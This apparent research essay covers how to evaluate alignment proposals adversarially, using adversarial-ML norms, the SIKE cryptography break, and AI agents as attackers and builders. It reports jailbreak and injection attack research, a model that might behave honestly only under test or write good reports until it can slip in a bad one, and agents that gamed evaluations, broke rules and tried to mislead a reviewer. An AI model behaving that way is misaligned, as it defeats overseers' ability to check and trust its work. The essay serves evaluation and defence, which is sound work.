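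Alignment researchers have a deeper dispute, over how far people can rely on controlling AI systems. *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be* responds to the concern that AI systems built with current methods will be too alien to trust. It defends a plan to control their motivations and options well enough that people can use their work to make the next generation safe. An Arbital article is much more pessimistic about relying on control, arguing that people can't expect to win a security contest against something far more intelligent. It suggests that a security expert asked for an operating system that had to stay unhackable for a century to save the world should answer, "Please don't have the fate of the world depend on that."

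A model could recommend a training method for its successor, and the method could have a flaw that people can't see. Everything could look fine in testing, and the successor could be doing most of the work by the time the flaw matters. Ten thousand good research reports wouldn't rule this out, because a misaligned model would have every reason to write good reports until it could get away with a bad one.

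Refusing the model's help could be dangerous too. If other companies keep building more capable systems, and human researchers can't solve alignment in time without help, a strict standard might leave everyone with a worse method. So people who agree about the failure story can still disagree about what to do, because they disagree about how much time there is or whether companies would wait.

Some of this disagreement goes away if developers consider each of the model's tasks separately. A model can look for bugs that people then reproduce, or write proofs that a program checks. Mistakes in that work are much easier to notice, so testing may be good enough. The same reasoning doesn't apply to deciding whether a new training method is safe, because people would have to rely on the model's judgement where they can't check it.

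### Choosing a problem without adversarial examples in it

In *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, Carlini advises alignment researchers to avoid problems that require solving adversarial examples in full. He first shows them a graph of progress on the image version. Accuracy under attack was rising almost in a straight line in 2020, which had made him fairly optimistic, but it then leveled off. An alignment proposal that works only if some neural network resists every possible attack takes on the same unsolved problem.

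He said there were lots of ways to avoid this but didn't list them in the talk. CaMeL is one example, since it limits what a deceived model can do. For weapons, developers could try to keep the most dangerous information out of the training data. A prompt can't make a model repeat a recipe it never learned, although a capable enough model might work the recipe out.

Yudkowsky reaches a similar conclusion from a much more pessimistic starting point. In MIRI's dialogue, he argues that developers should never let an AI system run a search that would hurt them if it found something, and shouldn't rely on having blocked every result it might find. Arbital likewise recommends that the first line of defense be an AI that doesn't want to hurt anyone, with barriers only as a backup. Pope, who rejects most of Yudkowsky's security thinking, also wants to avoid creating an adversary, but he and Yudkowsky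 disagree about how hard that is.

Carlini did not assume that language models would be as hard to defend as image classifiers, because an attacker has far fewer options with text than with pixels. He worried more that someone could solve the problem without anyone being able to tell.

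## How evaluations of alignment proposals should be run

Carlini's own field gave him good reason to worry about whether anyone would recognize a solution. In 2019, he and his colleagues turned the mistakes they kept finding into a checklist for testing image defenses. They included each item because it would have exposed several bad evaluations they knew of. They also told readers not to follow the list blindly, because a useless defense could pass every item, and adversarial training, among the strongest defenses they knew of, didn't pass them all.

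*The Attacker Moves Second* updated the advice for language models with four lessons: small fixed tests can mislead, automated attacks are useful but can't establish robustness, human attackers are still worth recruiting, and automated judges can be unreliable. Most of these lessons also apply to alignment proposals, though following each one has drawbacks.

### Norms and the failures behind them

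A builder should start with a claim that some experiment could refute. "Our method makes models honest" doesn't qualify, because the builder can explain away any particular lie. An experiment could refute the claim that an image defense withstands changes of up to 8/255, but many jailbreak defenses have no such limit, so nobody can say exactly what they are supposed to withstand. A precise claim may still leave out something people care about. For example, the certified classifier labelled a swan as a hook even though its guarantee about small changes held.

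The claim needs a threat model suited to the defense's purpose. A filter against spammers who can't see inside it needs a different test from the vision system of a self-driving car, where there may be no attacker but the worst case still matters. An alignment proposal should likewise specify what might search for its flaws, whether that is users, the training process or a model with aims of its own. A threat model also protects builders by limiting what an attack may do. Stanislav Fort could show that the first attack on his defense exceeded the limit only because one had been set. Real attackers, however, don't have to stay within that limit.

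Breakers should design their attacks after the builder has finalized the method. MetaSecAlign looked safe until attackers adapted their attacks to it. Carlini and colleagues add that builders shouldn't test only with the attack they trained against, even if it was the strongest one known, because the model may have learned to resist that attack and little else. Each new proposal needs skilled people to design new attacks against it.

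With several attacks, the way evaluators combine the results matters. Suppose one attack makes a model fail on questions 1 to 4 out of ten, and another on questions 5 to 8. Each leaves the model with a score of 60%, but an attacker who can try both will succeed on eight questions. Let $f$ be 1 when the model behaves correctly and 0 when it fails, and let $A$ be the set of attacks. Then

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{x}\min_{a\in A} f(a(x))\;\le\;\min_{a\in A}\frac{1}{n}\sum_{x} f(a(x))$$

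Evaluators should report the left-hand side, which is 20% here, and not the 60% on the right.

The people who attack a proposal should be independent of the people who designed it, because designers who have spent months on a method find it hard to sincerely try to break it. Tramèr and colleagues circumvented thirteen defenses whose designers had nearly all run their own adaptive tests. But designers also know best where the weak points are, so Nasr and colleagues recommend that designers spend some time attacking their own defense by hand.

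Outside testers need everything the builders know, including the code, so that they don't waste time rebuilding the defense. Athalye and colleagues spent five times as long rebuilding the defenses from the 2018 conference as attacking them. Carlini and colleagues therefore want designers to release the code, the exact model they tested, and a single command that runs the whole defense. An AI company that is unwilling to publish its best model's weights can still give outside testers full access in private, but then everyone else has to trust the testers.

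Evaluators may keep the test questions secret. The 2019 paper says a secret must be easy to replace and that nobody should be able to work it out by querying the system. A hidden test is easy to replace if the evaluators can write new questions, but it gradually becomes less secret if builders see their score after every attempt, because they can learn about the test from the scores.

A report should also say how hard the breakers tried and what didn't work. Papers that break defenses usually describe only the successful attack. Tramèr and colleagues suspect that designers keep testing badly partly because papers rarely show them how to find an attack. Their own paper describes each case from the first reading, through the early guesses, to the final attack. If a proposal survives, the failed attempts are most of the evidence in its favour, so readers need to know whether two people tried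 for an afternoon or ten people tried for a month. Such reports take a long time to write and may give real attackers ideas.

Evaluators should restart the test after every repair. Sabre's designers repaired it more than once, and a different attack broke each new version. Rerunning only the old attacks takes less work and can reveal a failed repair, but it can't show that a repair worked.

Someone also has to check the judge, which is usually another language model. Nasr and colleagues checked every successful attack by hand. In a larger test, people can label a random sample and use it to correct the count. If a model lies in a share $p$ of its answers, and the judge catches a share $s$ of the lies and wrongly flags a share $w$ of the honest answers, the judge will report a rate of

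$$r=s\,p+w\,(1-p)$$

Suppose the model lies 4% of the time, and the judge catches 80% of the lies and wrongly flags 5% of the honest answers. The reported rate of lying is 8%. After some new training, the model lies just as often but more subtly, and the judge catches only 40% of the lies. The reported rate falls to 6.4%, so the training seems to have cut lying by a fifth when it hasn't cut it at all. Evaluators therefore need to recheck the judge's accuracy on the newly trained model's answers.

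### A plan for testing an honesty method

In an invented example, a company has a training method meant to stop a model from saying things it knows to be false. The model first answers a question in a neutral setting. It then gets the same question with a reason to lie, such as a sales target or a boss who wants good news, and training rewards it for repeating its first answer.

A model that gave the same false answer in both settings would earn full reward, so the evaluation needs facts that the evaluators control. For instance, they could give the model a stock list showing that a product has sold out, then have a customer ask whether it is available.

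| Part of the plan | Decision before testing starts |
|---|---|
| Claim | When the model has a reason to lie about something it has just read, it lies at most 1% of the time on average, and at most 10% of the time in any one permitted scenario |
| Threat model | Breakers know the method and have the weights. They may write the instructions, the documents and up to 20 user messages, but may not retrain the model or alter its internal activity |
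| Not a lie | Fiction, role-play that the user asked for, honest mistakes and refusals to answer |
| Version | The company hands over one model and can't change it during the test |
| Breakers | Two outside teams and several automated attackers, with four weeks and a payment for each confirmed break |
| Judges | A language model sorts the answers. Two people who don't know which model wrote them check every alleged break and a random sample of the rest |
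| Report | Every scenario the breakers tried, with the hours and computing power they used |
| Repair | A changed model starts again from the beginning, with new scenarios |

Either part of the claim can fail. To test the average, people outside the company write 3,000 separate conversations, and the claim fails if the model lies in 40 or more of them. A model that lies exactly 1% of the time would lie in about 30, and would reach 40 by chance less than 5% of the time. If the true rate were 2%, the claim would fail more than 99% of the time.

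For the worst case, the breakers can search for the full four weeks but submit only 50 scenarios. The evaluators run each one 20 more times and count eight or more lies as a break. Without these fresh runs, the breakers could try thousands of scenarios and submit one that had produced many lies by chance. If the model lies exactly 10% of the time in a scenario, the chance of eight or more lies is about 0.04%, so even 50 such scenarios would produce a false break only about 2% of the time. If it lies half the time, the chance is 87%.

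If the breakers find no flaw in the company's model in four weeks, they may just be bad at their job. To check, the evaluators should secretly include a second model with a planted flaw, such as lying about prices whenever a document mentions a competitor. If the breakers miss that flaw, their failure to break the company's model is only weak evidence in its favor. Some conversations should also come from real use, since a model that recognizes a test may be honest only during the test.

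Passing would still provide little evidence about facts that only the model knows. In the SmartVault problem, nobody can write the equivalent of the stock list.

### How cryptographers organise their breaking

In December 2016, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) began a public competition for encryption methods that quantum computers couldn't break. *Status Report on the Fourth Round of the NIST Post-Quantum Cryptography Standardization* (Alagic, Bros and colleagues, 2025) describes several rounds of public comments, conferences and attacks. Each team had to list the known attacks on its method and estimate how much computation each would take. By the fourth round, teams could make only small changes.

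One candidate, SIKE, entered in the first round and reached the fourth in July 2022. Within weeks, the mathematicians Castryck and Decru broke it in *An efficient key recovery attack on SIDH*. In SIKE, each user's secret is a route between two mathematical objects called elliptic curves, but the user also publishes where the route sends two extra points. These points let an attacker check a guess about one part of the route. If the guess is right, a theorem from 1997 guarantees that a certain calculation ends in a pair of elliptic curves, which almost never happens if the guess is wrong.

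An attacker can therefore recover the secret piece by piece. A secret with 100 pieces, each with three possible values, has about $5\times10^{47}$ combinations, but an attacker who can check each piece separately needs at most 300 guesses. Castryck and Decru's program broke a version of SIKE meant for real use in about ten minutes on one processor core. According to their 2023 talk, the best general attack before theirs took about $\sqrt[4]{p}$ steps, which is more than $10^{32}$ for the 434-bit prime $p$ used in this version.

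SIKE was broken after more than four years of official review, and the design behind it was eleven years old. Inside Quantum Technology's *Moody* reports that Dustin Moody, who led the project at NIST, saw the break as proof that the process was working. The break came before SIKE became a standard, but NIST planned to choose one or two of the four remaining candidates, and the attack could have come after that choice. A participant posting on NIST's public forum as Doge Protocol (2022) argued in *Key recovery attack on SIDH* that the programme should continue indefinitely, since the approved methods might break too.

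NIST also prepares for breaks by choosing methods that depend on different mathematical problems, so that a single discovery can't defeat them all. AI developers could do something similar, since two safeguards that rely on the same grader may fail together.

Microsoft had offered $50,000 for breaking a smaller version of SIKE. Sutherland (2022), in *Castryck-Decru attack on SIKE SIDH*, found that the new program broke it in under five minutes. A bounty on a weakened version can give early warning because it should fail first, though here the same program broke the full version too. A company could similarly offer bounties for finding flaws in smaller models, but a large model may have flaws that a small one lacks.

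Castryck and Decru posted their attack with working code, and the SIKE team acknowledged that the method was insecure and advised people to stop using it. When people already depend on a system, whoever breaks it should usually tell its makers before anyone else, as Tramèr and colleagues did with the designers of the thirteen defenses.

A good report of a break also explains how widely the break applies. Castryck and Decru's attack needs the two extra points, so it doesn't obviously apply to related methods that keep them private. Other researchers soon removed most of the attack's remaining assumptions and ruled out some proposed variants. When an alignment proposal fails, it would be similarly useful to know which component caused the failure and which other proposals use that component.

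### When nobody agrees on what a break is

Cryptographers could agree that SIKE had failed because they had a definition of success. NIST's definition amounts to a game. The attacker sees an encrypted key and a string of digits that is equally likely to be that key or random. The attacker may ask for the decryption of anything else, then must guess whether the string is the key. The method is secure if no attacker with realistic computing power can do noticeably better than chance. An attacker who can recover the secret decryption key will guess correctly every time.

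Alignment researchers have no such game to define honesty, let alone being safe to trust with research. ARC's judges had to decide which contest entries worked and admitted that many of these decisions were fuzzy. Without a definition, a builder can dismiss a real break as an honest mistake, and a breaker can claim a break by stretching the meaning of "harm".

It would help if both sides labelled the same 100 borderline cases before the test. If they disagreed about 20 of them, they could rewrite the rules while neither side knew whom the change would favour. A neutral referee could settle any remaining disagreements. If people still can't agree on most cases, evaluators can publish the evidence, but they have no sensible basis for paying a bounty or announcing that a proposal passed.

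### AI systems as breakers

In *Automated Discovery of Adaptive Attacks on Adversarial Defenses*, Yao, Bielik and colleagues (2021) automated part of the work of designing adaptive attacks, which Tramèr and colleagues had concluded in 2020 "cannot be automated". Their tool has a collection of attack algorithms, loss functions and ways to remove or replace parts of a network. It first looks for a version of the defended model that is easier to attack, then tries many combinations of attack algorithm and loss function on a few images and keeps testing the best ones on more.

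The tool found clearly stronger attacks than the standard set for ten of 24 defenses and did about equally well on the rest. In the most extreme case, accuracy under attack was 77.64% with the standard set and 26.87% with the tool. When Yao and colleagues removed the method that Tramèr and colleagues had used to reduce k-Winners-Take-All's accuracy to 0.16%, the tool found a different attack that reduced it to 2.31%. The tool could combine only the parts people had given it, and Yao and colleagues thought that inventing truly new attacks could not yet be automated.

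Their results also show why evaluators should report how much effort they put into an attack. In a test of k-Winners-Take-All with smaller permitted changes, accuracy fell from 63.56% when each attack had at most a few seconds per image to 17.70% when it had 30 seconds.

Language models can read a defense's code and write an attack on it. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2025) tested this on published image defenses and on simpler ones written as exercises. The best group of agents broke 87% of the exercises but only 37% of the published defenses. Claude Sonnet 3.5 and Claude Opus 4 broke similar shares of the exercises, 75% and 79%, but 13% and 30% of the published defenses. So a tester who measured an automated breaker only on exercises could badly misjudge it. These models are now old, and current ones would probably break more.

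*Claudini* (2026) describes agents that write new attack algorithms by starting with more than 30 existing methods, testing variations and building on the results. The best new method made a model that screens messages for danger classify 80% of the harmful test requests as safe, compared with 47.5% for the best old one. Against a large version of MetaSecAlign, the best new methods succeeded every time, while the best old one succeeded 82% of the time even after tuning. The agents had developed these methods on other models, with the unrelated goal of making those models produce random strings of text.

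Most of the progress came from combining and tuning old ideas. Claude Opus 4.6 reduced its error measure to 0.12 when it had the full library of methods, but only to 2.12 when it started with one method and internet access.

The agents also gamed their own evaluation. After about 95 versions, one agent ran out of real improvements and began using attack strings longer than the rules allowed and searching for lucky starting points. Its training score improved a lot, but its results on hidden test cases didn't. The hidden cases therefore provided an independent check on the breakers' work, as an independent test does for builders' work.

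*Claudini* proposes that any new defense should survive this kind of attack before anyone trusts it. That is a sensible minimum where the attacker can see the weights, but surviving the attack would not prove that a defense works. Nasr and colleagues warn against treating automated attacks as a target for defenses, since designers could learn to beat those attacks without removing the weakness.

Mao, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Hacks Agents*, built a breaker that works more like the builder-breaker method. Before each attack on a coding agent, it has to write down why the attack should work and what evidence would prove that explanation wrong. In one case, six routine edits, each harmless alone, together removed a security check from a software project. The system keeps an explanation only if at least one attack based on it succeeded and

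$$n_{\text{conf}}\ge 3\quad\text{and}\quad\frac{n_{\text{conf}}+1}{n_{\text{obs}}+2}\ge 0.6$$

where $n_{\text{obs}}$ is the number of conclusive tests and $n_{\text{conf}}$ the number that supported the explanation. Three confirmations in four tests are enough, since 4/6 is about 0.67, but three in five aren't, since 4/7 is about 0.57.

With one try per new case and no further searching, these explanations led to successful attacks 47.0% of the time, compared with 32.8% for the strongest rival. On one of the three benchmarks, however, the attacks published with the benchmark did about as well. When Mao and colleagues removed the part of the system that regularly criticised its explanations, success during the search hardly changed, from 74.00% to 72.46%, but success on new cases fell by 17.78 points. A breaker can evidently find many attacks without understanding why they work. The explanations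 also helped with defense, as fixing the conditions they identified reduced attack success on one benchmark by about 41 points.

So the 2020 conclusion no longer holds in general. Agents can now do much of the tuning that Tramèr and colleagues thought only people could do, which means retesting after every repair takes far less human work. People still have to choose the claim, check the agents for cheating and decide whether a strange result is a break.

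### AI systems as builders

*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, a 2026 project by Chen, Wen and Kirchner from Anthropic's fellowship programme, automated the builder's side. It gave AI agents ten problems to fix in small open-weight models, including deception, flattery and giving in to jailbreaks. For each problem, five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. An agent would propose a training method, describe it in a short paper before seeing any results, train the model for about half an hour, and share its score with the others.

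The score came from three to five public benchmarks. For each benchmark $b$, Chen and colleagues calculated how much of the gap to a perfect score the method had closed, and then took the geometric mean:

$$c_b=\frac{\text{score}_b-\text{baseline}_b}{1-\text{baseline}_b},\qquad C=(c_1c_2\cdots c_k)^{1/k}$$

Raising a score from 0.4 to 0.7 closes half the gap to 1.0. A method that closes half the gap on two benchmarks and none of it on a third scores zero overall, so an agent can't do well by ignoring a difficult test.

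The leading method for every problem also improved results on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The improvements carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger, and almost all of them showed up in open-ended conversations with Petri, the automated auditor. Experienced human researchers had submitted ideas for seven of the problems, and on those the agents' best method beat the best human idea after 6.4 hours on average. The comparison favours the agents because the people couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results.

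It also favours them because the winner was the best of roughly 150 methods. If all 150 were equally good and random noise had a standard deviation of 3 points, the best would look about 8 points better than it was. Chen and colleagues partly addressed this by using the hidden benchmark to choose among the leading methods and Petri to test the choice.

The agents were optimizing against fixed tests, so they could have learned the tests instead of fixing the problem. When Chen and colleagues gave them only one benchmark per problem, the improvement didn't generalize. A fixed test can also miss side effects. A check on general ability rejected methods that made the model clearly worse, but it could reliably detect only drops of more than about 11 to 13 points. Instruction-following scores fell on all ten problems, by 9.5 to 12 points on five of them.

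A monitor and a second review confirmed that agents cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In 26 of these, the agent reran the same method, hoping to get a better score by chance. In ten, it wrote training data that copied a benchmark's format, and in eight it tried to mislead the reviewer about a forbidden plan (some attempts involved more than one of these). None of the cheating produced a winning method, but Chen and colleagues note that their agents weren't trying very hard to avoid detection.

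In a separate experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 trained an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours, the early version reached an alignment score of 65%, close to the released model's 72%. But here Sonnet 5 was optimizing the Petri score, so Petri could no longer serve as an independent test.

For deception, the agents optimized their scores on a benchmark called MASK while another, DeceptionBench, stayed hidden from them. That would be a good way to develop the honesty method in the plan above, but the outside breakers would still have to test the result, because they can invent situations that neither benchmark contains.

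### Objections to strict norms

Strict norms slow down useful work. Four weeks of outside attacks would be excessive for a small change that makes a chatbot flatter people less. A young researcher with a new idea may not have the resources for them, but can still publish the idea with a modest claim and a quick test. The full process is for claims that people will rely on when a failure would be serious. Some of the norms save time, however, since breakers who have the code don't need to rebuild the defense.

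Carlini and colleagues don't count attacks outside the stated threat model as breaks, which protects builders from being judged on claims they never made. But that rule also gives builders an incentive to claim very little. Evaluators can respond by giving two separate verdicts, one on whether the claim held and one on whether it covers enough for the intended use. The honesty method might work as claimed in text conversations and still be unsuitable for an assistant that takes spoken instructions.

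Another objection is that a broken method may still reduce risk. Tramèr and colleagues said only that the tests hadn't shown the worth of the ideas behind the thirteen defenses, not that the ideas were worthless. Suppose 1,000 people try to misuse a model that would otherwise help all of them. A new filter stops 90% of the 990 casual attackers but none of the ten persistent ones, who adapt to it. Successful attempts fall from 1,000 to 109. Whether that is good enough depends on how much harm a single success could do.

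This argument is weaker when the adversary is the model itself. Users differ in skill and patience, so a weak filter stops many of them, but copies of one misaligned model would probably all find the same way around it.
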